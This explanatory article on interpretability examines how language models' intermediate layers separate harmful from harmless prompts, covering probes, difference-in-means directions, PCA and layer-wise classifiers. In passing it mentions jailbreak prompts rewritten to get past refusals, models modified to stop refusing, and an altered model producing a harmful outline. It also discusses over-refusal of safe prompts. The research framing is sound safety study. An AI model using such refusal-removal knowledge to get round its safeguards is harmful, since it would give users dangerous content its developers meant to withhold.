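# How language models represent harmful and harmless prompts in their intermediate layers

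## The residual stream and the path from prompt to reply

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers of chat assistants train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and to answer the rest. Before producing the first word of a reply, the network computes many intermediate vectors, each a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers use these vectors to investigate whether the network represents the request as harmful and whether it is about to refuse.

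A classifier trained on the vectors may be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even if nothing later in the network depends on the information it relies on. To find out whether the model uses that information, an experimenter has to change the vectors and see whether the reply changes.

### From tokens to hidden states

Almost all of this research concerns decoder-only transformers, the design behind the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. The example in this section is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, given a harmless example request from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024): "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health."

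A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on English text. The words in this request are short and common, so the nine words and the full stop should take one token each. The chat software adds ten formatting tokens around the request, for a total of 20.

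The model then looks up each token in an embedding table and gets back a vector of 4,096 numbers. At this stage "yoga" has the same vector in every sentence. Context comes in over the next 32 layers, each of which contains an attention block followed by a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ on entering layer $l$. Arditi and colleagues give the two updates as

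$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The equations leave out two details, the handling of word order and a rescaling of the vector before each block.

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ uses only that position and the ones before it. The vector at "yoga" can therefore reflect "List three benefits that" but not "physical health". Similarly, if only the last few words of a request make it harmful, the vectors before those words cannot reflect the harm.

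Each attention block in this model has 32 heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the work of a head into steps. The head multiplies the vector at every available position by a matrix, takes a weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second matrix and adds the product to the vector at position $i$. The weights depend on how well position $i$ matches each of the others. In effect, a head copies information from one token's vector into another's. The MLP, by contrast, takes the vector at a single position, expands it to 14,336 intermediate numbers, and returns 4,096 numbers to add back at that same position.

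Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, named the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. Its value at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*, or activation. For the yoga prompt there are 33 hidden states per token, one from the embedding and one after each of the 32 layers. That makes 660 vectors for 20 tokens, or about 2.7 million numbers. (Stopping halfway through each layer as well, after attention and before the MLP, would bring the count to 1,300 vectors.)

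Papers differ on whether they count the embedding as a layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B with 33 layers, while Meta's paper lists 32. Some authors also number layers from zero and others from one. "Layer 12" in two studies of the same model may therefore well refer to two neighbouring layers, which complicates finer comparisons but doesn't affect broad claims about early and late layers.

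### Why later layers can read what earlier layers wrote

Both updates are additions. Apply them 32 times and the state that leaves the last layer is

$$x_i^{(33)} = x_i^{(1)} + \sum_{l=1}^{32}\big(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $a$ and $m$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP blocks add. The final state is a sum of 65 terms: one embedding and 64 updates.

Suppose an attention block in layer 8 adds a vector $v$ to the state at the last position. In layer 20, $v$ is still one of the terms in the state $x$. A block takes in information by projecting the state onto directions it learned in training. If one of those directions is $w$, the projection is $w \cdot x = w \cdot (x - v) + w \cdot v$, and $v$ contributes the same amount as it did in layer 9, apart from rescaling. The layers in between don't have to copy $v$ forward. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues describe the stream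 as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They call projecting the state "reading" and adding to it "writing", and both terms are still used.

A later layer can erase what an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads do this, and suggested that crowding in the stream is the reason. In Llama 3 8B, the first 16 layers contain 229,376 MLP neurons, all writing into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or about 56 neurons per dimension. A hidden state in the middle of the network is therefore a sum of many overlapping contributions.

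There is also no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 coordinates to mean anything, because the whole space could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So researchers look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates, and test whether harmful and harmless prompts lie at different points along them.

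The experiments in the 2021 paper covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so they give limited evidence about how large models solve problems. The residual stream is still a sum in models of any size, because that follows from the architecture.

### The chat template and the last position

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the 4,096 numbers into 128,000 scores (logits), one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position. At "three", for example, it outputs a distribution over the tokens that might follow "List three". These predictions are useful in training, but in a chat the user has already typed the prompt, so only the distribution at the last position matters. It predicts the first token of the reply. The software picks a token from that distribution,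 appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again for the next one.

The token at the last position depends on how the prompt is formatted. A *base* model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to continue text of all kinds. Given the bare yoga request, it might continue with two more exercise questions. An *instruct* model has had further training to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. That training uses a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply the *post-instruction tokens*. Llama 3 has five: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break.

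These tokens are useful because they carry no content of their own. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) takes hidden states from the last five positions because the states there contain less of the particular subject of the request, and because the model is at that point preparing its first output token. The yoga prompt and a request for a phishing email both end with the same double line break. Its embedding is the same in both cases, and an MLP block works only on what is already at its own position, so any difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the last position must have entered through attention.

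The output at this position also gives a cheap estimate of whether a refusal is coming. Chat models open their refusals with a few stock phrases, "I cannot" in the case of Llama 3. Arditi and colleagues collect the tokens that begin such phrases into a set $R$ and add up their probabilities,

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

before taking the log-odds. For Llama 3 the set contains one token, "I". Siu and colleagues object that the estimate can fail in both directions, since a reply may begin "I can do that!" or "Here's why I cannot help". The objection is fair, and it applies to single replies more than to averages over a hundred prompts. Arditi and colleagues themselves fall back on the full text of the reply for their main results.

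Base models and reasoning models need a different choice of position. Base models come without this training on a template, so *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), which compares 18 base models with their instruct versions, reads the base models at the final token of the input. The main comparison therefore changes the formatting along with the training, though the paper also checks six pairs on the same input at the same position. Reasoning models write a long train of thought before they answer, so the end of the prompt determines only how the thinking starts. For these models, Weng and colleagues use the position just before the first visible token of the answer.

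### The logit lens

The unembedding normally acts on the state that leaves the last layer. Every earlier state has the same length, though, so a researcher can just as well apply it after layer 10 or layer 20 and look at which tokens come out on top. This is the *logit lens*, a technique from 2020. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, it is

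$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(x^{(l)}\big) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big[x^{(l)}\big]\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that comes before it. The formula is the model's full computation with every later update set to zero. With a harmful prompt one can follow, layer by layer, how the "I" of "I cannot" climbs past its competitors. Weng and colleagues build their measure of refusal this way, comparing the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words at each layer. They use it to work out what attention and MLP blocks each contribute to refusal.

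The lens works much better in late layers than in early ones. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten or so most frequent tokens in the language dominate the early guesses. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) confines its analysis to the last ten layers because training never fits intermediate states to the final unembedding. A layer may hold information in another format, in which case the lens will return noise. If a refusal first shows up in the lens at layer 25, that is therefore only weak evidence that it arose there.

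Belrose and colleagues describe a further fault, which they call bias. On average over a large body of text, the lens gives some vocabulary items more probability than the model's final output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the mismatch was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, they report a gap of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that convert its states into the format of the last layer. The lens is trained to match the model's own final output, without outside labels. It gave lower bias and better predictions throughout. A lens trained on a base model, LLaMA 13B, also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the LLaMA lens did about as well as one trained directly on Vicuna. Chat training apparently left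 the format of the hidden states largely unchanged, at least the part relevant to predicting the next token.

Even a good lens shows only information that takes the form of a next token. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The model could easily represent a request as dangerous without any top-ranked token showing it.

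### Which prompts count as harmful, and three labels

In practice, researchers take harmful prompts from a few public lists. Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, in 2023 with a study of attacks on chat models. HarmBench, from 2024, is a standard test of how well models resist automated attacks. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment and privacy. Harmless prompts usually come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions for training assistants. Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful training prompts from AdvBench and two smaller sets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. Their prompts include a harmful request for a guide to cheating in online exams by hacking and a harmless request for a Memorial Day speech.

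The two lists differ in many ways besides harm, including subject and tone, and a vector that separates them could be responding to any of these differences. *XSTest* (2023) provides harder prompts. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Refusing a safe prompt is called *over-refusal*. For example, "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running program, is safe, and the unsafe version is "kill a person".

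The Python example also shows that "harmful" can describe different things. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the model refuses, and whether the reply is harmful. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, the reply is harmless whether the model explains the command or declines to discuss violence, so a label for harm in the reply cannot detect the needless refusal. Other combinations also occur. Arditi and colleagues show a reply, from a model they had altered, that opens by declining and then supplies a harmful outline. Another reply they show, to a request for proof that the Earth is flat, corrects the claim without refusing or including anything harmful.

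Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each item and found that they agreed more about refusal than about harm. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harm in the request and 0.50 for harm in the reply. A classifier that predicts "harmful request" almost perfectly from hidden states was therefore probably tested on easy prompts.

In the usual prompt sets, the first two labels, harmfulness and refusal, almost always match. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues strengthened this match in their validation and test sets by removing harmful prompts that seemed likely to get an answer and harmless ones that seemed likely to get a refusal. This filtering makes sense for finding a direction that controls refusal, but nobody can tell from those prompts whether a hidden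 state reflects the harm in the request or the refusal to come. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, add the two missing groups, harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts.

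## Using a chosen layer as a feature map

Longer prompts produce more hidden states, so a researcher has to turn each prompt into a single fixed-size vector before comparing prompts of different lengths.

### One vector per prompt

A *feature map* is a function that does this. Let $T$ be the formatting step, which either leaves the prompt $p$ bare or wraps it in the chat template. Let $l$ be the layer, and let "pool" be a rule that turns the states at all token positions into one vector. Then

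$$\phi(p) = \mathrm{pool}_i\; x_i^{(l)}\big(T(p)\big)$$

The layer, the position or pooling rule, and the formatting make up the *extraction protocol*. Changing any of them gives a different feature map, even with the same model and prompts.

The simplest pooling rule, last-token pooling, keeps only the state at the last position. Mean pooling averages the states over all positions. Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across positions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares four protocols: max pooling and last-token pooling, each with bare and with templated prompts.

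Max pooling usually produces a vector that is not a hidden state the model computed, because different coordinates can come from different tokens. The result also depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. Longer prompts tend to give larger values, since an extra token can raise a maximum but never lower it.

Here "feature map" has its mathematical sense, a function from inputs to points in a vector space. In image networks, the term usually means a grid of one filter's responses at every location in the picture. The closest equivalent in a language model would be the full table of states at one layer, with a row for each token, but pooling removes the token positions.

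### What a linear classifier can express

A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot \phi(p) + b$ and checks whether it is positive. Only the step from the vector $\phi(p)$ to the score is linear, because the model computes the vector from the text through many non-linear layers.

A linear classifier that works directly on the words, giving each word a weight and adding up the weights, cannot make some simple distinctions. For example, two harmless requests about a hospital patient are how to prevent an infection and how to speed up a recovery, and two harmful ones are how to prevent a recovery and how to speed up an infection. The harmless pair contains exactly the same words as the harmful pair, so the two pairs have the same total weight. No choice of weights can therefore put both harmful requests above a threshold and both harmless ones below it.

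A transformer can combine the words before a linear classifier reads its state. An attention head can copy information about "prevent" into the state at "recovery", and an MLP can then add a vector that appears only for the harmful combinations. After that layer, a single weighted sum is enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. So when a linear classifier does well on new prompts, we can reasonably conclude that the earlier layers have already computed most of the distinction.

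A more flexible classifier supports a weaker conclusion. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters on the last-token state from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They report F1 scores of 99% on the plainly worded part of the WildJailbreak dataset, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. They conclude that the model holds safety information in linearly separable form. Their experiment can't show that, because six non-linear layers may compute a distinction that no weighted sum of the state's 4,096 numbers expresses.

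Linear classifiers can overfit too. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can split $d+1$ points in any way, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Llorente-Saguer fits directions to 200 prompts in spaces of 896 to 2,048 dimensions. Some linear classifier would separate those prompts perfectly even if their labels were random, so only results on held-out prompts count as evidence.

### Why researchers often prefer a middle layer

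In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used every layer of several models as a feature map for 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, even though the last layer has had the most processing. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise while keeping most of the useful information, and that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective, such as next-token prediction. Their comparison with image models gives this some support. Four image transformers that don't predict the picture piece by piece kept improving up to the last layer, while AIM, which does, peaked in the middle. However, BERT, a text model that reads in both directions, also did better at an intermediate layer,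 so next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports related evidence from multilingual models: correlations across languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then fell. This pattern would fit a network whose first and last layers process a particular language and whose middle layers deal more with concepts.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer 44% of the way through each of three models before testing for truthfulness and sentiment. Averaged over concepts, that layer scored within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in each model. The choice is less predictable for harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer picked layers by their results on a separate validation set, choosing layer 5 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct but layer 22 of 24 in Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct.

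### Difference in means, Fisher's discriminant and the logistic probe

Let $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ be the average feature vectors of the harmful and harmless prompts used for fitting. The *difference in means* is

$$\delta = \mu_H - \mu_N$$

Dividing $\delta$ by its length gives a unit direction $u$, and the *projection score* of any prompt is

$$s(p) = u \cdot \phi(p)$$

A common threshold is the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes, $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\cdot(\mu_H + \mu_N)$.

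A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on hidden states. The usual kind is logistic, and it outputs a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid p) = \sigma\big(w \cdot \phi(p) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this uses every training example, whereas $\delta$ depends only on the two averages.

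Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, corrects the difference in means for how the vectors spread out within each class. If $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, Fisher's direction is

$$w_F \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\delta$$

Of all directions, this one gives the largest gap between the average scores relative to the spread of scores within a class. When the spread is the same in every direction, $\Sigma_W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $w_F$ points along $\delta$. The two also agree whenever $\delta$ lies along one of the principal axes of the spread. Otherwise they differ. (Llorente-Saguer labels the difference in means "LDA", the usual abbreviation for Fisher's method, which is accurate only in these special cases.)

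The logistic probe finds the same direction as these methods under stronger assumptions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, proves that logistic regression finds Fisher's direction when data is unlimited and the two classes have equal covariance. For the midpoint to be the right threshold, the classes should also have bell-shaped distributions and be equally common, according to *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026).

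To see what the correction does in two dimensions, suppose three harmful prompts have feature vectors (3,1), (4,2) and (5,0), and three harmless ones have (1,1), (0,2) and (2,0). The averages are $\mu_H = (4,1)$ and $\mu_N = (1,1)$, so $\delta = (3,0)$ and $u = (1,0)$. The score is the first coordinate, which is 3, 4 and 5 for the harmful prompts and 1, 0 and 2 for the harmless ones.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in all nine harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 1. The second coordinate alone would give 0.5, or chance, because its values are 1, 2 and 0 in both classes.

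The midpoint threshold is 2.5. A new prompt at (2.2, 5) scores 2.2 and so counts as harmless.

Fisher's method reverses that verdict. In both classes, prompts with a high first coordinate tend to have a low second one, and the within-class covariance is

$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying its inverse by $\delta$ gives a vector in the direction (4,3). The harmful prompts now score 15, 22 and 20, the harmless ones score 7, 6 and 8, and the midpoint is 13. The new prompt scores 23.8, well above the midpoint, so this classifier labels it harmful. Both classifiers label the six original prompts correctly but disagree about the new one. Neither label for the new prompt is very reliable, because its second coordinate is more than twice as large as any in the fitting data.

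Datasets of real hidden states often have fewer examples than dimensions, in which case $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker instead use $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Increasing $\lambda$ brings the direction closer to the difference in means, and decreasing it applies more of the correction. They tested directions across a range of $\lambda$ values as probes and as steering vectors, which are added to hidden states during a run. In all three models, the best steering direction for both truthfulness and sentiment was closer to the difference in means than the best probe direction was.

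*The Geometry of Truth* had found something similar by adding directions to the hidden states of Llama 2 models to make them treat false statements as true and true statements as false. The difference in means outperformed the logistic probe and a third method in seven of eight conditions, although all three classified the statements about equally well. Neither experiment involved harmful prompts, but both suggest that the most accurate probe for harm may not point in the direction the model relies on.

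### What PCA and t-SNE pictures show

Many papers show the separation by plotting the prompts in two dimensions. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most without using the labels, and plot each prompt by its scores on the first two directions. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) contains a well-known example, in which harmful and harmless queries occupy different regions and logistic regression easily fits a boundary between them. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of plot for the final-layer, last-token states of 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, both before the model starts to reason and before it starts to answer.

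A PCA picture displays harm only if harm accounts for a large share of the variation. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the relevant formula. For two classes of equal size, the total covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma_W + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

The second term comes from the difference between the classes and is largest when half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. Llorente-Saguer found that for harmless prompts alone, the leading component lay an average of 82 degrees from the harm direction.

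The leading components may well track something other than harmfulness. In *The Geometry of Truth*, states read at the last word of each statement sometimes clustered by that word. For example, true and false statements ending in "China" clustered together. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), malicious prompts clustered with harmless rewrites that kept their structure.

The other popular method, t-SNE, arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It doesn't preserve distances between clusters, its axes have no fixed meaning, and the standard version has no formula for placing a new prompt. It therefore gives no direction or threshold for classifying prompts. A clear gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't establish that a linear classifier would work, and an overlap in a PCA plot doesn't rule out a linear classifier, because the PCA plot shows only two of the dimensions.

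### Detection in twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer's study reports measurements rather than visualizations. It covers models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). From each family, it tests a base model, an instruct model and a variant that others had modified to stop it refusing requests. Because base models have no chat template, the main protocol uses max pooling over prompts without one.

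The fitting set has 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The test set has 670 harmful prompts, from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 750 harmless ones, from Alpaca and XSTest. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt, because a full stop alone had separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99.

Besides the difference in means, the study uses a direction called Soft-AUC. This starts from that difference and adjusts $w$ to maximise a smooth version of AUROC, the average of $\sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big)$ over all pairs of a harmful vector $x_i$ and a harmless vector $x_j$. The table gives each direction's average over the 12 models and the results of three separate safety classifiers on the same test prompts.

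| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Leading component of harmless prompts | 0.665 | 1% |
| One random direction | 0.64 | 3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |

For the last column, the threshold sits at the point where 1% of harmless prompts score above it. An AUROC of 0.982 sounds nearly perfect, yet at that threshold one harmful prompt in five gets through. The formula that Ying and colleagues use for bell-shaped scores explains why:

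$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to averages about 3 standard deviations apart. The 1% threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.6 below the harmful average, so we would expect it to catch about 74% of harmful prompts. Catching 95% would require an AUROC of about 0.9975, so small differences near the top of the AUROC scale can greatly change how many harmful prompts are caught.

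The detection rates are also less certain than the AUROCs. One per cent of 750 harmless prompts is seven or eight, so a few unusual prompts determine the threshold. For the Qwen2.5 base model, the difference in means detected 66% of harmful prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 76%.

The random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.64, and one reached 0.74, so 0.5 is not always the right baseline. Part of the excess over 0.5 comes from the scoring, since Llorente-Saguer flips the sign of an unsupervised direction when that improves its AUROC. The rest is presumably because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in so many respects that almost any direction captures some of the difference.

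The Soft-AUC direction also worked on harmful prompts from sources not used in fitting. It separated HarmBench prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.961, and JailbreakBench prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.962. The difference in means leveled off by fifty examples per class. In Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. Variants altered to stop refusing scored within 0.007 of the matching instruct models, which suggests that a prompt's harmfulness can still be detected when the model no longer refuses. All the prompts were single-turn, in English and not deliberately disguised.

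The protocol made more difference than the fitting method. On the four instruct models, the Soft-AUC direction caught 81% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms with max pooling over bare prompts. Using the last token of the bare prompt lowered this to 69%, and using the last token of the templated prompt raised it to 91%. Sadeghi and Becker also used bare prompts, but for truthfulness and sentiment they found that the last token beat max pooling in all three of their models. One possible reason is that a harmful phrase can come anywhere in a request, and the model hasn't been trained to begin an answer after the last word of a bare prompt.

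### What an angle of 73 degrees means

The two pooling rules also lead to different directions. Llorente-Saguer gave the four instruct models templated prompts and compared the max-pooling direction with the last-token direction at the same layer. The angle between them averaged 73 degrees and ranged from 63 degrees in Gemma 3 to 78 in Qwen2.5. The comparison used Soft-AUC for max pooling and difference in means for the last token. The difference in fitting method probably accounts for little of the angle, since the two methods gave directions only 9 degrees apart on average under the main protocol.

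The cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, so each unit direction has a component of 0.29 along the other. Unrelated vectors are usually nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, although a 73-degree angle between them would be unremarkable in two or three dimensions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in $d$ dimensions each coordinate is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one behaves like a single coordinate, and *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives the same figure for the cosine's expected size. In about 1,000 dimensions this is 0.03, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Llorente-Saguer's random directions were 88.1 degrees from the difference in means on average.

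By that standard, the two directions are clearly related, since 0.29 is about nine times the typical random value. But the standard assumes that every direction is equally likely, and hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. In an extreme case from *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the expected cosine between random tokens in two layers of XLNet. Two directions estimated from such data may share a large component just because both lean towards the few directions along which hidden states vary most.

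Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the size of this effect in *SteerCheck*, using a direction for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They computed its cosine with random vectors. The standard deviation was 0.014 for vectors drawn evenly from the whole space and 0.338 for vectors confined to the top eight principal components. A cosine of 0.29 would therefore be very unusual for a vector drawn from the whole space but ordinary for one confined to those components.

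Evenly drawn random vectors are also a weak baseline for interventions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that such vectors changed the model's output less than random vectors drawn to match the covariance of real hidden states. Llorente-Saguer does not use a covariance-matched baseline, so it remains unclear whether the max-pooling and last-token directions share anything specific to harm, though the two are far from identical.

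Even so, each direction also separates the classes in the other protocol's vectors. The max-pooling direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 on last-token vectors, and the last-token direction had 0.940 on max-pooled ones. This is possible because separation depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. Along a direction at angle $\theta$ to $\delta$, the gap shrinks to $|\delta|\cos\theta$, but the classes still separate well if the spread along that direction is small enough.

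Ying and colleagues propose a measure of similarity that takes the spread into account:

$$\frac{u^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,u}\;\sqrt{v^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}}$$

The weighted cosine between two probes, each trained on a different dataset, can predict how well the first probe will do on the second dataset. It explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition tested, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6%.

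### Removing the direction and fitting again

If harmful and harmless prompts differ along a single direction under a given protocol, removing that direction should make them hard to separate. Llorente-Saguer tested this on the four instruct models by replacing each vector $x$ with $x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$, where $u$ is the difference-in-means direction, and then fitting a new Soft-AUC direction. With max pooling over bare prompts, the average AUROC fell to 0.598, and two models were close to chance. With the last token of templated prompts, it fell to 0.780. The paper reports this last-token test twice, and the second set of results averages 0.713. The two sets agree for the Qwen models but not for Llama (0.813 and 0.601) or Gemma (0.788 and 0.729).

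The fall is weaker evidence than it seems for Llorente-Saguer's conclusion that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. Once $u$ is removed, the harmful and harmless vectors in the fitting set have the same average, so every direction gives the two classes the same average score. If the scores are bell-shaped, every direction then has an AUROC of 0.5, whether the prompts originally differed in one coordinate or in a thousand. In the six-prompt example, Fisher's direction used the second coordinate to help separate the classes. Removing (1,0) leaves only that coordinate, which has the same three values in both classes, so the AUROC is 0.5.

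The AUROC of 0.780 that remains on the test prompts is more informative, because it shows that the removed direction missed some of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. One likely reason is that most of the test sources were not used in the fitting. Harmful prompts in HarmBench, for example, may differ from harmless ones along a somewhat different direction than those in AdvBench do.

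A second version of the test removes the last-token direction from max-pooled vectors at the same layer. After refitting, AUROC changed by at most 0.02 with templated prompts and 0.01 with bare ones. The max-pooled difference in means kept 89% to 98% of its length with templated prompts and at least 99% with bare ones. The two protocols therefore don't depend on a single shared direction. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that these measurements can't show whether the protocols capture two views of one feature or two separate features.

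## How the separation changes from early to late layers

Researchers can fit a direction or a classifier at every layer to find where representations of harmful and harmless prompts become separable. For chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, published estimates range from the first layer to the middle of the network. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures separation.

### Weak classifiers at every layer

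Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained two classifiers on the last-token state at every layer. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between classes, and a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. They called these classifiers weak and reasoned that if even a weak classifier can sort the states, the model must already represent harmful and harmless prompts differently.

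The study covered base and chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its 500 harmful prompts came from the AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT collections. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each wrote 250 harmless ones. The test used 30% of the prompts, which the classifiers had not seen in training.

Accuracy in separating harmful from harmless prompts was near chance on the embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. It was about the same for base models as for chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and recognise unethical requests in their early layers.

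The paper gives exact figures for a version of the task with a third class, jailbreak prompts. These are harmful requests that an attack method has rewritten to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of prompts each classifier labelled correctly in four of the ten models, where guessing would get a third right.

| Model | Classifier | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
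|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SVM | 31.3 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| | Neural network | 32.9 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SVM | 31.3 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| | Neural network | 32.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | SVM | 31.3 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 82.2 | 90.2 | 97.1 |
| | Neural network | 32.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
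| Mistral 7B v0.1 | SVM | 31.3 | 39.1 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| | Neural network | 32.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

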